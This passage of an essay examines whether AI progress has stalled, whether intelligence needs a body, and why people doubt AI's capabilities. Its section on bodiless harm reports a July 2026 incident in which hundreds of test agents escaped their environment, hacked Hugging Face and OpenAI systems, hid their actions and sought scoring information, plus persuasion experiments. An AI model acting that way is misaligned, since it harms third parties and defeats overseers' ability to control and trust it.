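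This kind of post-training can't stay cheaper than pretraining if developers keep scaling it up so quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they were multiplying the computing power used for it by ten every four months. Starting from 1% of the pretraining budget, it would match that budget after eight months, and further increases would cost as much as scaling up pretraining. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought this rate of growth could last little more than a year, which gave anyone expecting a slowdown a specific reason to look for it in the second half of 2026.

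### Measuring progress on one scale

A single benchmark is a poor way to tell whether progress has slowed, because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero while a test is too hard, climb quickly, then flatten as they approach 100%. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gets round this by combining 37 benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on each one depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

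score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Suppose a is 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one point above it scores 73%. But going from three points above the difficulty to four raises the score only from 95% to 98%, so the improvement looks much smaller even though the gain in capability is the same.

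Epoch AI's software finds the model capabilities and test difficulties that best fit all the scores. Models that have never taken the same test can share a scale as long as other models' scores connect the tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
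| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

(The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a separate Epoch AI page, and its tables differ slightly from one edition to the next.)

The longest flat stretch came right after GPT-4, when the best score rose by 0.3 points in almost a year. Few people said then that AI had hit a wall. Many were saying so by November 2024, just after o1-mini had raised the record from 130 to 136.6, a bigger gain than in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

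Progress has not stopped, at least on what these benchmarks measure, and the index does not show it slowing. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 15.8 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The slowdown that might have followed once easy post-training gains ran out had not appeared by September 2026, though the estimate allowed for it to start a little later.

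The index is too imprecise to detect short pauses. The 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and three points either way is about two and a half months of progress. No model in the table beat Claude Fable 5 for almost three months after its release in June 2026, so someone who looked at the end of August might have thought that progress had stopped. Progress had looked much the same in the autumn of 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Ostrovsky (2025), in *3 Common Misunderstandings About AI in 2025*, quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who called that model's jump in performance "as big as we've ever seen". The researcher worked for the company that made the model, but Epoch AI's figures also show a new record, three points above GPT-5. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed a change at about the same time, and wrote that models had crossed an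 "invisible capability line" beyond which many harder coding problems became possible.

A better argument for a slowdown is that progress is becoming more expensive. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports, that OpenAI's spending on computing power for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If spending nearly doubles and capability rises by the same number of points each year, each point costs more. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise the AAAI report, told Live Science that gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". He was right about the expense, but scaling laws predict diminishing returns of this kind, which slow progress only when developers can no longer afford to keep increasing their spending.

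### Longer tasks and harder tests

METR's time horizon is a useful check on the index because it is measured in a skilled person's working time, a unit that means something outside AI. METR has people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits an S-shaped curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

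METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 61-fold improvement. Epoch AI had calculated a 25-fold improvement from an earlier version of the test. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Since estimates of the improvement between the same two models can differ by more than a factor of two, a small change in the trend may not mean much. But the gains in later models are far too large for these revisions to explain. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

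METR says that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A model that completes nearly all of them might also manage a week's work, or might fail at tasks slightly longer than the longest one tested, and the results can't distinguish the two. METR can still estimate a horizon by fitting a curve to the results, but the estimate depends heavily on a few long tasks. METR's horizons refute the claim that progress stopped in 2025, but they can't show whether it slowed in the second half of 2026.

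Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement, but models soon approach the maximum score. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

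The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and its corrected version of Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems, so the scores of OpenAI's models deserve extra caution. Even so, errors in the original problems can't account for most of a rise from 5% to nearly 100%. With scores this high, Tier 4 can no longer measure further progress, and future models' scores will level off even if the models keep improving.

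ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules and goal of small interactive puzzles by trying things, without instructions. People can solve all of the puzzles. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that passes the model its observations and carries out its actions. That harness had features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory of what had happened so far. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare the model with others because it came from the standard harness. The S-shaped curve also makes this rise look more dramatic than it was, since scores climb fastest in the middle, but the rise is still hard to reconcile with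 the claim that progress had stopped.

Scores on other tests have also risen. Stanford HAI reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions that specialists wrote to be difficult for AI, and concludes that AI is outpacing the benchmarks meant to measure it. The newest evidence about future progress is METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, published in November 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the following 12 months. But the estimate was subjective, and METR's view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during its work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public can't check it.

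### Flawed tests and modest results at work

Sceptics have good reason to distrust benchmarks. For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was one of the main measures of AI programming ability. Models have to fix real software faults, and tests check their fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit which found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark had lost its value.

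OpenAI also checked 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A perfect programmer who had never seen the tests might therefore score only about 84%. A reader who saw scores level off near that point could wrongly conclude that AI had reached its limit, when the faulty tests were the cause.

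AI progress can look faster than it is when test questions have leaked into the training data, and flawed tests can make it look as if it has stopped. The remedy is to rely more on problems that developers can't have trained on, such as mathematical conjectures that were open until AI systems proved them. Those proofs suggest that progress has continued, but they cover a narrow range of work.

Results outside benchmarks are often weaker. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's own results on real research tasks as flat during 2026, while its benchmark scores rose quickly. If he is right, this is evidence that progress slowed in one important kind of work. A model may get better at every step a benchmark covers while still failing at a step it leaves out, such as noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. This wouldn't mean that models stopped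 improving at other things, and one company's tasks over less than a year are limited evidence.

A randomised trial in 2025 tested whether AI helps novices with practical work in a biology laboratory, and found no significant benefit. This matters for safety because many warnings about AI and biological weapons assume that AI would help people with little training. But a trial of this kind can miss a moderate benefit. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and even a model with perfect knowledge can't do the physical work for them. The trial measured how useful those models were to beginners at one time, so researchers would have to repeat it with newer models to find out whether models were still improving.

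The best evidence of a gap between activity and results comes from programming. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports on research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads.

This can happen because coding is only part of the work needed to release a program. Suppose it takes up 36% of that work, and the rest goes into deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the total time falls to 77% of what it was, and a team can release 1.3 times as many programs. (1 − 0.36 + 0.36/2.8 is about 0.77, and 1/0.77 is about 1.3.) The 36% share is an assumption chosen to fit the result, but it is plausible. With that share, even infinitely fast coding would allow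 only 1.6 times as many releases. Downloads depend on how much software people want, which AI does little to change.

People who judge AI by its effect on their work or the economy may see little change while the models improve quickly. They are right that a higher score is not the same as a more useful product, and that AI is changing work more slowly than its promoters promised. But it doesn't follow that capability has stopped rising. In a passage Ostrovsky quotes, the policy researcher Helen Toner says AI may keep getting better and also "keep sucking in important ways".

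### Whether today's methods can match people

No measurement so far has refuted the claim that today's methods will never reach human ability. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, still holds this view. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His argument is partly about errors and partly about the physical world, which raises the separate question of whether intelligence needs a body.

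LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that a model that produces one token at a time will tend to go astray in long answers. If each step has a small chance e of a fatal mistake, the chance of getting through n steps without one is

(1 − e)^n

With a 1% chance of error at each step, a model has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and almost no chance of completing 1,000. The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the model never notices a mistake and goes back to fix it, and reasoning systems sometimes do. Even without such corrections, the calculation gives no fixed ceiling. The number of steps a model can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can manage. LeCun's argument would establish a limit only if there were an error rate below which these models can't go. The growing time horizons METR has measured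 suggest that models had not reached such a rate by early 2026.

Russell has a different argument. He told Live Science that current systems are "large feedforward circuits", in which information passes through a fixed number of layers and never loops back. Some concepts need a loop, such as whether a chain of stones on a Go board is connected. A person can check by following the chain from stone to stone, however long it is. A fixed circuit has a limited number of steps, so for long chains it has to approximate the answer from many stored patterns, and it will have gaps where no pattern is stored. Russell's evidence is that ordinary players have beaten Go programs that were supposed to be superhuman.

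This applies to a single pass through a network. A model that writes out a chain of thought runs the network again for every token and can use what it has already written, which gives it a loop of sorts. Even so, the Go defeats are a warning that a system can be better than any human on average and still fail in ways no human expert would.

Many researchers seem to share Marcus's view that reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols. Of those who answered the AAAI survey's questions on reasoning, 62% estimated that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. It is unclear how anyone would count the symbolic share. For example, a language model, which is a neural network, can write a proof that Lean, a symbolic program, then checks. Marcus can cite this combination as support for his view, but his opponents can reply that the network found the proof.

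The Decoder lists more specific gaps from the AAAI report, including long-term planning, memory of past events and the ability to keep learning. Planning has clearly improved, since agents can now complete tasks that take a skilled person many hours. Learning from experience remains a serious weakness. A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so it can use past attempts only by keeping notes or having them in the text it reads. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures whether AI improves at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, and reports that AI struggles to do so.

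On the other side, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told an interviewer in 2024 that critics had said at every stage that scaling was about to fail, because the data would run out or models couldn't reason, but that it had continued each time. He also said that the rate of improvement "does make you think" AI would match people by 2026 or 2027, according to The Star. Scaling's record is a good reason to distrust any confident prediction of a ceiling, but it can't rule one out, because trends that eventually levelled off also had long records of growth.

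Experts can also expect human-level AI without expecting today's methods to produce it. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thought AGI was likely before 2100, which is compatible with the AAAI result because 75 years is plenty of time to invent new methods.

Both sides would have to agree on what counts as a current method before any result could settle the matter. A reasonable definition would be a neural network that developers pretrain to predict tokens, improve with reinforcement learning and connect to ordinary software tools. If developers had to add a separate system for learning or planning, built on different principles, LeCun and Marcus could fairly claim that today's methods had not been enough.

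A convincing test would give an AI system built with today's methods a series of unfamiliar jobs, each lasting months, with the same training and feedback that a human newcomer receives. The jobs should come from many occupations, and the developers shouldn't know in advance which ones. If the system learned the jobs as well as competent people do, the claim that today's methods must fall short of human ability would be false, at least for non-physical work.

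Failure would be harder to interpret, because the next model might pass. The sceptics' case would become strong if scores on such tests stayed flat for several years while developers kept multiplying their computing power, and stronger if a system of a different design then passed with less computing power. Flat scores would be much weaker evidence if investors had already stopped paying for bigger models.

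## The belief that intelligence needs a body

Some people who object that a chatbot has no body mean that it can't be intelligent, while others mean that it can't hurt anyone. Saying that AI is "only software" can also mean either. A system's intelligence doesn't determine whether it can hurt people, so the two claims need separate evidence.

Members of the public seldom raise the question of whether intelligence needs a body unless prompted. The argument that it needs embodiment, meaning a body that senses and acts in the physical world, comes mainly from philosophers, roboticists and psychologists. Some think an intelligent system must act, some that it must have senses, and some only that its words must connect with the things they stand for, which is called grounding. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* points out that grounding can also come from outside the body, for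 example from the constant pull of gravity. An argument that intelligence needs senses doesn't show that it needs a body, since a camera on a tripod has a sense of a kind but hardly a body.

### Skill and the body

In 1972 most AI researchers were writing programs that applied explicit rules to lists of facts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do*, published that year, that people mostly act without using either. A good tennis player returns a serve without calculating the ball's path, and couldn't write down rules that would let a beginner do the same. Dreyfus thought that such bodily skill underlies the rest of human intelligence, including the parts that look like pure reasoning.

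Dreyfus also thought that having a body solves a problem that programmers had failed to solve. Anyone who walks into a room could state an endless number of facts about it, nearly all of them irrelevant. A program with a list of those facts would need rules for picking out the relevant ones, then more rules for when to apply those rules, and so on. He thought people avoid this because their bodies, needs and habits make some things stand out. An introduction he added in 1979 gives the example of a chair, which we couldn't sit on if our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's.

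Dreyfus was largely right about rule-based programs, which never acquired much common sense. Language models differ because nobody writes their rules or lists their facts. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, suggests that their enormous training text may supply much of the background that Dreyfus thought a machine without a body would lack. A chatbot can explain why a flamingo would need a different chair. It can also give sound advice on returning a tennis serve, though it lacks the physical skill to return one. Nobody has shown how much the lack of such skills matters to other kinds of thinking.

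In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), Rodney Brooks, who was then building robots at MIT, argued that perceiving and acting are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can do both. He pointed out that creatures that could move about and sense their surroundings took billions of years to evolve, while writing is only about 5,000 years old.

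Brooks therefore built his robots' control systems in layers, from the bottom up. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards places that looked interesting. Each layer linked sensing directly to action, and no central program held a map of the room, because the robot could look at the room instead. One of these robots, Herbert, wandered around the laboratory collecting empty drink cans.

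The time evolution took to produce an ability is a doubtful guide to how hard engineers will find it to build. AI systems have since proved open mathematical conjectures without first learning to pick up a can. This is strong evidence that a system doesn't need its own body to do work that people regard as highly intelligent. Brooks's supporters can answer that these systems learned from text written by people with bodies, and so borrowed the results of evolution. That seems true, but it is a weaker claim than the popular one, because it requires only the people who wrote the text to have bodies, not the system itself.

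Children learn to count on their fingers, and this may well be how people come to understand numbers. But Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 correctly using a different method, so the example doesn't show that intelligence needs a body either.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition would lead the learner only to more characters to look up.

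Harnad thought an adult might just manage it, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, because she already speaks a language and knows what the world is like. The hopeless case, as *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) also describes it, is to learn Chinese this way as a first language. Harnad's worry, quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024), was that a computer's symbols have a meaning that is merely "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Readers understand the output, but the computer has only the characters. (Bender's octopus, which knows how people use the word "bear" but has never met one, is in much the same position.)

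According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad was criticising AI built from rules and symbols, and he proposed fixing it by combining the symbols with neural networks that learn to recognise things through the senses. He never concluded that machines can't mean anything.

Not every word needs its own link to the senses. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, treats a dictionary as a network in which each word depends on the words that define it. A learner who knows "horse" and "stripe" from experience can learn "zebra" from the definition "a horse with stripes", even if she has never seen one. If she knows neither word, further definitions help only if they eventually lead to words she does know. The paper also examines how small a starting vocabulary could be and still let her learn the rest from definitions. So even on Harnad's terms,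 a system might need direct experience of only some of the things it can discuss.

Language models can do far more with ungrounded text than the dictionary example suggests. In *Language writ large*, Harnad still holds that the models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the ability to connect words with things by sensing and acting. But he suggests that human language on a huge scale has constraints of its own, which could account for some of the coherence in what the models write. His claim is now about meaning, and it gives little basis for predicting what the models will be unable to do.

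### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun makes the argument by comparing the amount of data in text with the amount a child sees. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his estimate that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. By the same estimate, a four-year-old has taken in roughly as much through her eyes alone. gentic.news' *The Intelligence Gap* gives two of the figures behind the comparison, that the largest models train on about 30 trillion words and that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours.

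In an earlier version, which Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out, the child was far ahead. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and LeCun put the flow at 10 bytes a second per fibre:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The text came to 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. So the child had seen nearly 60 times as much data, which LeCun rounded to 50.

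| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per fibre per second | 10 | about 0.9 (implied by the total) |
| What the child has seen | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes |
| What the model has read | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child compared with model | about 60 times as much | about the same |

The result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can determine precisely, and also on what counts as the text. Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate for the indexed web was 510 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 20 times what the child has seen in LeCun's later version. Most of that text is junk or duplication, but much of what a four-year-old sees is also repetitive.

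Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Counting them gives an hour in front of a blank wall the same weight as an hour at the zoo. Le records LeCun's answer that the repetition in video is useful, because a system can learn by predicting one part of a scene from the others. He may be right, but his argument is about the kind of data, and the byte totals add little to it.

Children born blind are a bigger problem for the claim that visual data matters so much. They receive none of it and still learn to talk and reason. They do have hearing, touch and a body that moves, so their case is not evidence against the claim that intelligence needs a body.

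The comparison is more persuasive for words. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or some 60 million by the age of five. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, nearly 190,000 times as many. Children clearly have some advantage that makes up for the difference. It could be the body, but it could also be what they inherit from evolution, or adults who talk to them about whatever they are looking at. And a less efficient learner can still learn a great deal from 190,000 times as many words.

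LeCun wants to replace language models with systems that learn from video. They would predict roughly how a scene will develop rather than every pixel, and so ignore details that nobody could guess. The Next Web describes this as a $1 billion bet. If it succeeds, LeCun will have been right that text is too limited a source to learn from, but the systems would still be running in a data centre and, like chatbots, would have no body.

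### Thinking without senses

Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, responds to the principle behind these arguments, that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense. He counts awareness of one's own body and movements as a sense, so his response also covers most arguments that thinking requires a body.

Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental images. He sees no contradiction in the idea that it could judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He holds that if we can coherently conceive of something, we should accept that it is possible unless we find a reason not to, and he then looks for such reasons.

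One possible basis for the belief that intelligence needs a body is the theory that all concepts are built from sensory experience. Chalmers finds this plausible for "red" but much less plausible for "two". Psychologists still disagree about how much people's abstract concepts depend on the senses, but he thinks the current evidence goes against a sensory basis for mathematics. Even if all human thought were built from sensory experience, it wouldn't follow that all thought must be. He takes a similar view of theories that thinking requires a body or action, accepting that some thinking depends on the body but denying that all of it does.

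A pure thinker could think about numbers, logic, causes and itself, but Chalmers thinks it could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", or perhaps "walking" and "dancing". He compares it to Mary, from a well-known thought experiment, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She can use the word "red" correctly and answer hard questions about it, but her understanding of it is incomplete.

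Unlike a pure thinker, a language model receives text written by people who live in the world. Witnesses described what Barack Obama did, others repeated the descriptions, and some of those words reached the training data. Chalmers argues that such a chain can be enough for a system to refer to Obama, much as a reader today can refer to Aristotle. Real text was caused by the things it describes, a connection that Harnad's dictionary learner lacks if its definitions are treated as bare strings.

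Text also preserves some of the world's structure. People write about orange as being between red and yellow, and north as being opposite south. Chalmers cites work by Ellie Pavlick and others in which models trained only on text arranged colours and directions in almost the same pattern as models also trained on images. He adds that the text-only version of GPT-4 did about as well on standardised tests, such as law exams, as the version also trained on images.

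Chalmers argues only that a lack of senses wouldn't prevent language models from thinking, not that they do think. He also doubts that a person born with no working senses would ever develop thought. And many philosophers doubt that being able to conceive of something shows that it is possible, since people once easily conceived of water that wasn't made of hydrogen and oxygen. Still, anyone who says that a system without a body can't be intelligent ought to be able to explain why.

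### Flowers, smells and the torso

Pavlick takes a more practical approach in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*. She argues that informed people can disagree about grounding in theory, so researchers should check whether ungrounded models differ measurably from grounded ones, especially on concepts where the senses ought to matter.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared language models with people on a large scale. They used about 4,442 English words that people had already rated in two large studies. Some ratings had no direct link to the senses, such as how exciting a word is or how easily it calls up a picture. Others concerned the senses, such as how much people experience "flower" by smelling, and a third group concerned movement, such as how much they experience it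 with the torso. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini instructions that matched those given to the human raters.

People don't agree perfectly with one another, so the fair test is whether a model agrees with a person less than another person would. The researchers tested four models on seven scales that weren't about the senses or movement, and in 16 of the 28 comparisons they found no evidence that the model did worse. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement.

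Rating words one scale at a time could miss how the ratings fit together. For instance, pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is more similar to noodles overall. So the researchers also compared the models' whole pattern of similarities between words with people's, and the two again matched best on ratings that didn't involve the senses or movement.

This is what supporters of grounding would predict. The models learned from text which words people find exciting, and learned much less about what people do with their hands and feet. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also trained on images, came closer to people on ratings connected with vision, so some of what text leaves out can come from pictures. (GPT-4 was a stronger model than GPT-3.5 in other ways too, so images may not explain the whole difference.)

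But the result doesn't show a fixed limit on models without bodies. The four models were old by the time the study appeared. GPT-4 matched people on all seven of the non-sensory scales, four of the six for the senses and two of the five for movement, which is a good deal better than the totals suggest. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* also describes a later study in which researchers trained models on some of the human ratings and substantially improved their performance on this kind of task. That training didn't give the models a sense of smell, so either the ratings don't measure what smelling contributes, or a model can learn much of it second-hand.

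In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory information language already holds, and whether anyone can separate the two. They also suggest that some senses may add little to people's concepts, since vision seems to dominate and smell and taste seem to matter less.

Newer models still describe abstract concepts differently from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) took two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts and repeated them with 21 models. People tend to mention feelings, bodily sensations and social situations. The models' answers consistently differed from people's by a wide margin, though the gap was much smaller when the task was to give ratings. The researchers also found patterns of activity inside Google's Gemma models that correspond to sensory, emotional and social aspects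 of concepts. So the models seem to hold this kind of information but not use it as people do.

These experiments measure how closely models resemble people. A system could have quite unhuman associations with "flower" and still be an excellent botanist.

### Models that control robots

If the lack of a body were the main obstacle, developers could try to supply one. In 2023 Google DeepMind took a model trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on recordings of a robot arm at work. The resulting model, RT-2, represents each action as a short string of numbers for how far to move and turn the gripper and how wide to open it. Given a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the apple", it predicts the next numbers the same way it would predict words, and the arm carries them out.

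DeepMind reported that RT-2, a robot-control model trained on web data and robot recordings, succeeded 62% of the time with objects, backgrounds and instructions that weren't in the recordings, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the web training. RT-2 could use knowledge from the web, such as which object would serve as a hammer, to guide an arm that had never practised with one. This is evidence against a deep divide between knowledge from text and knowledge for action. Chalmers draws a similar lesson from experiments in which a little extra training adapted language models for physical tasks.

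However, the web training didn't teach RT-2 any new movements. It could apply its existing movements to new things, but it couldn't learn a new way of gripping from a written description. Such descriptions often leave out how a movement is done, as when a recipe says only to fold in the egg whites gently. This limit fits Xu and colleagues' finding that models were weakest on movement.

By April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence had a robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. It also made mistakes in choosing what to do next and in its movements. Physical mistakes, such as dropping a glass, are harder to correct than a bad sentence, which a model can delete.

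Practice is also slow to collect. A single robot running day and night would need about 22 months to match the 16,000 waking hours of LeCun's four-year-old. A hundred robots could do it in a week, but they would need varied homes and tasks to learn much. A company's video of a robot tidying a kitchen shows that the robot can do the job, but not how often it succeeds. A useful test would count every failure across a long list of chores in homes the company has never seen.

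People have good reason to say that AI can't yet do a plumber's job. But a model's inability to fit a pipe doesn't show that it is unintelligent, just as it wouldn't show that about a mathematician.

### How software can do harm without a body

Software can do harm without a body because much of the world now runs on instructions that arrive through a network. In May 2017, WannaCry, a malicious program that no one would call intelligent, spread between computers, locked their files and demanded payment, forcing hospitals in England to cancel thousands of appointments.

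AI agents have since broken into another company's systems without anyone asking them to. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) acknowledged a security incident that began while it was testing its models and affected Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, both independent organisations, examined the incident and estimated that about 700 agents were involved, which OpenAI confirmed. Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* reports that agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and in many cases tried to hide what they had done.

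The harm came from software pursuing a goal by means its developers hadn't allowed, which didn't require malice. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers that would help them pass a test, and that a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's account of the breach thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored.

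People often say they could just unplug a dangerous AI, but they would first have to know that something was wrong. In one case, an attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI did not work out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible.

Software can also act by spending money. A program with access to an account can rent computers, buy goods or hire someone to deliver a parcel, and the person who takes the job may never learn where the order came from. Fraudsters already work this way from other countries, harming people they have never met.

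AI can persuade people too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, paid them £140 an hour and offered prizes for the best results. Members of the public chatted by text with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, typically for about ten minutes. Afterwards they could give the charity any part of the £1 bonus they had earned for participating.

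People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something unrelated. Those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, over three times the effect.

The experiment shows that a system with no body can persuade people to give money, and do it better than professional canvassers when both work in writing, where a canvasser's face and voice are no help. The sums were small, the participants had signed up for a study, and about four and a half months later neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could persuade people to give up their savings.

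In related experiments on political opinions, the AI also beat champion debaters. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. Lacking a body was in effect an advantage, because the AI didn't have to type. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had been coached against it. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones, which is worrying if the person running the system doesn't care which it uses.

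Lacking a body restricts what AI can do. AI relies on people to build and power its computers, and any plan that involves physical work needs a robot or a person willing to do it. Banks and websites can demand proof of identity. These limits are good reasons to think some disasters are harder for software to cause than films suggest. Safety policy can also use these limits, for example through checks on who is paying for a service. But the events of July 2026 contradict the belief that software without a body is harmless.

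Dreyfus and Harnad could accept all of this without changing their minds. Harnad could say that the appeals for Save the Children meant nothing to the AI that wrote them, and Dreyfus could say that the AI had none of the experience that lets a person understand what a hungry child needs. Even if both were right, the appeals would have raised just as much money.

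## Why people doubt AI's capabilities, and the dispute over calling it denial

Knowing why someone holds a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. People may reject or accept a sound result for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as disliking the company behind it or owning its shares. But the causes of doubt can help predict whether better information would change people's minds. Experiments support some of the proposed causes, while others rest on little more than anecdote.

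### Free products and old models

Many people have rarely used the best systems. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman said the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% before the release to 7% (quoted in Willison, 2025). Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, the share rose from 7% to 24%.

Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) blames these habits for GPT-5 impressing the public much less than OpenAI had hoped. That explanation holds only if people kept asking questions that the older models could already answer, because anyone who tried a reasoning model on a hard problem for the first time should have noticed an unusually large improvement.

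Even a recent product can contain an old model. In April 2026 Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much weaker model than the typed version, one whose knowledge cutoff was two years old. People would naturally expect that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks this has produced two groups who talk past each other, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. One group judges AI by outdated models and laughs at their mistakes. The other uses the latest models for programming, mathematics or research, and has seen huge progress.

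The usage figures are real, though they come from OpenAI. The claim that old products make people doubt AI's capabilities is still an inference. Researchers could test it by giving randomly chosen people the best available model for several months and comparing their beliefs with those of people who kept the free one.

### Mistakes that no person would make

The evidence on how people react to AI's mistakes is better. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) mention in *Human Learning about AI* that ChatGPT passed a business-school course but couldn't count the letter "r" in "strawberry". The model receives text as tokens instead of letters, which makes the question harder for it than it looks. A person who couldn't count those letters would be very unlikely to pass the course, so people may conclude from the mistake that the model can't be good at anything.

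When judging people, it is sound to treat a mistake on an easy question as stronger evidence of low skill than a mistake on a hard one. Suppose half the applicants for a job are skilled, and that skilled applicants get an easy question wrong 1% of the time and unskilled ones 20%. If an applicant gets it wrong, the chance that she is skilled drops from 50% to about 5%. If the question is hard, and skilled applicants miss it 50% of the time and unskilled ones 90%, a wrong answer lowers that chance only to about 36%.

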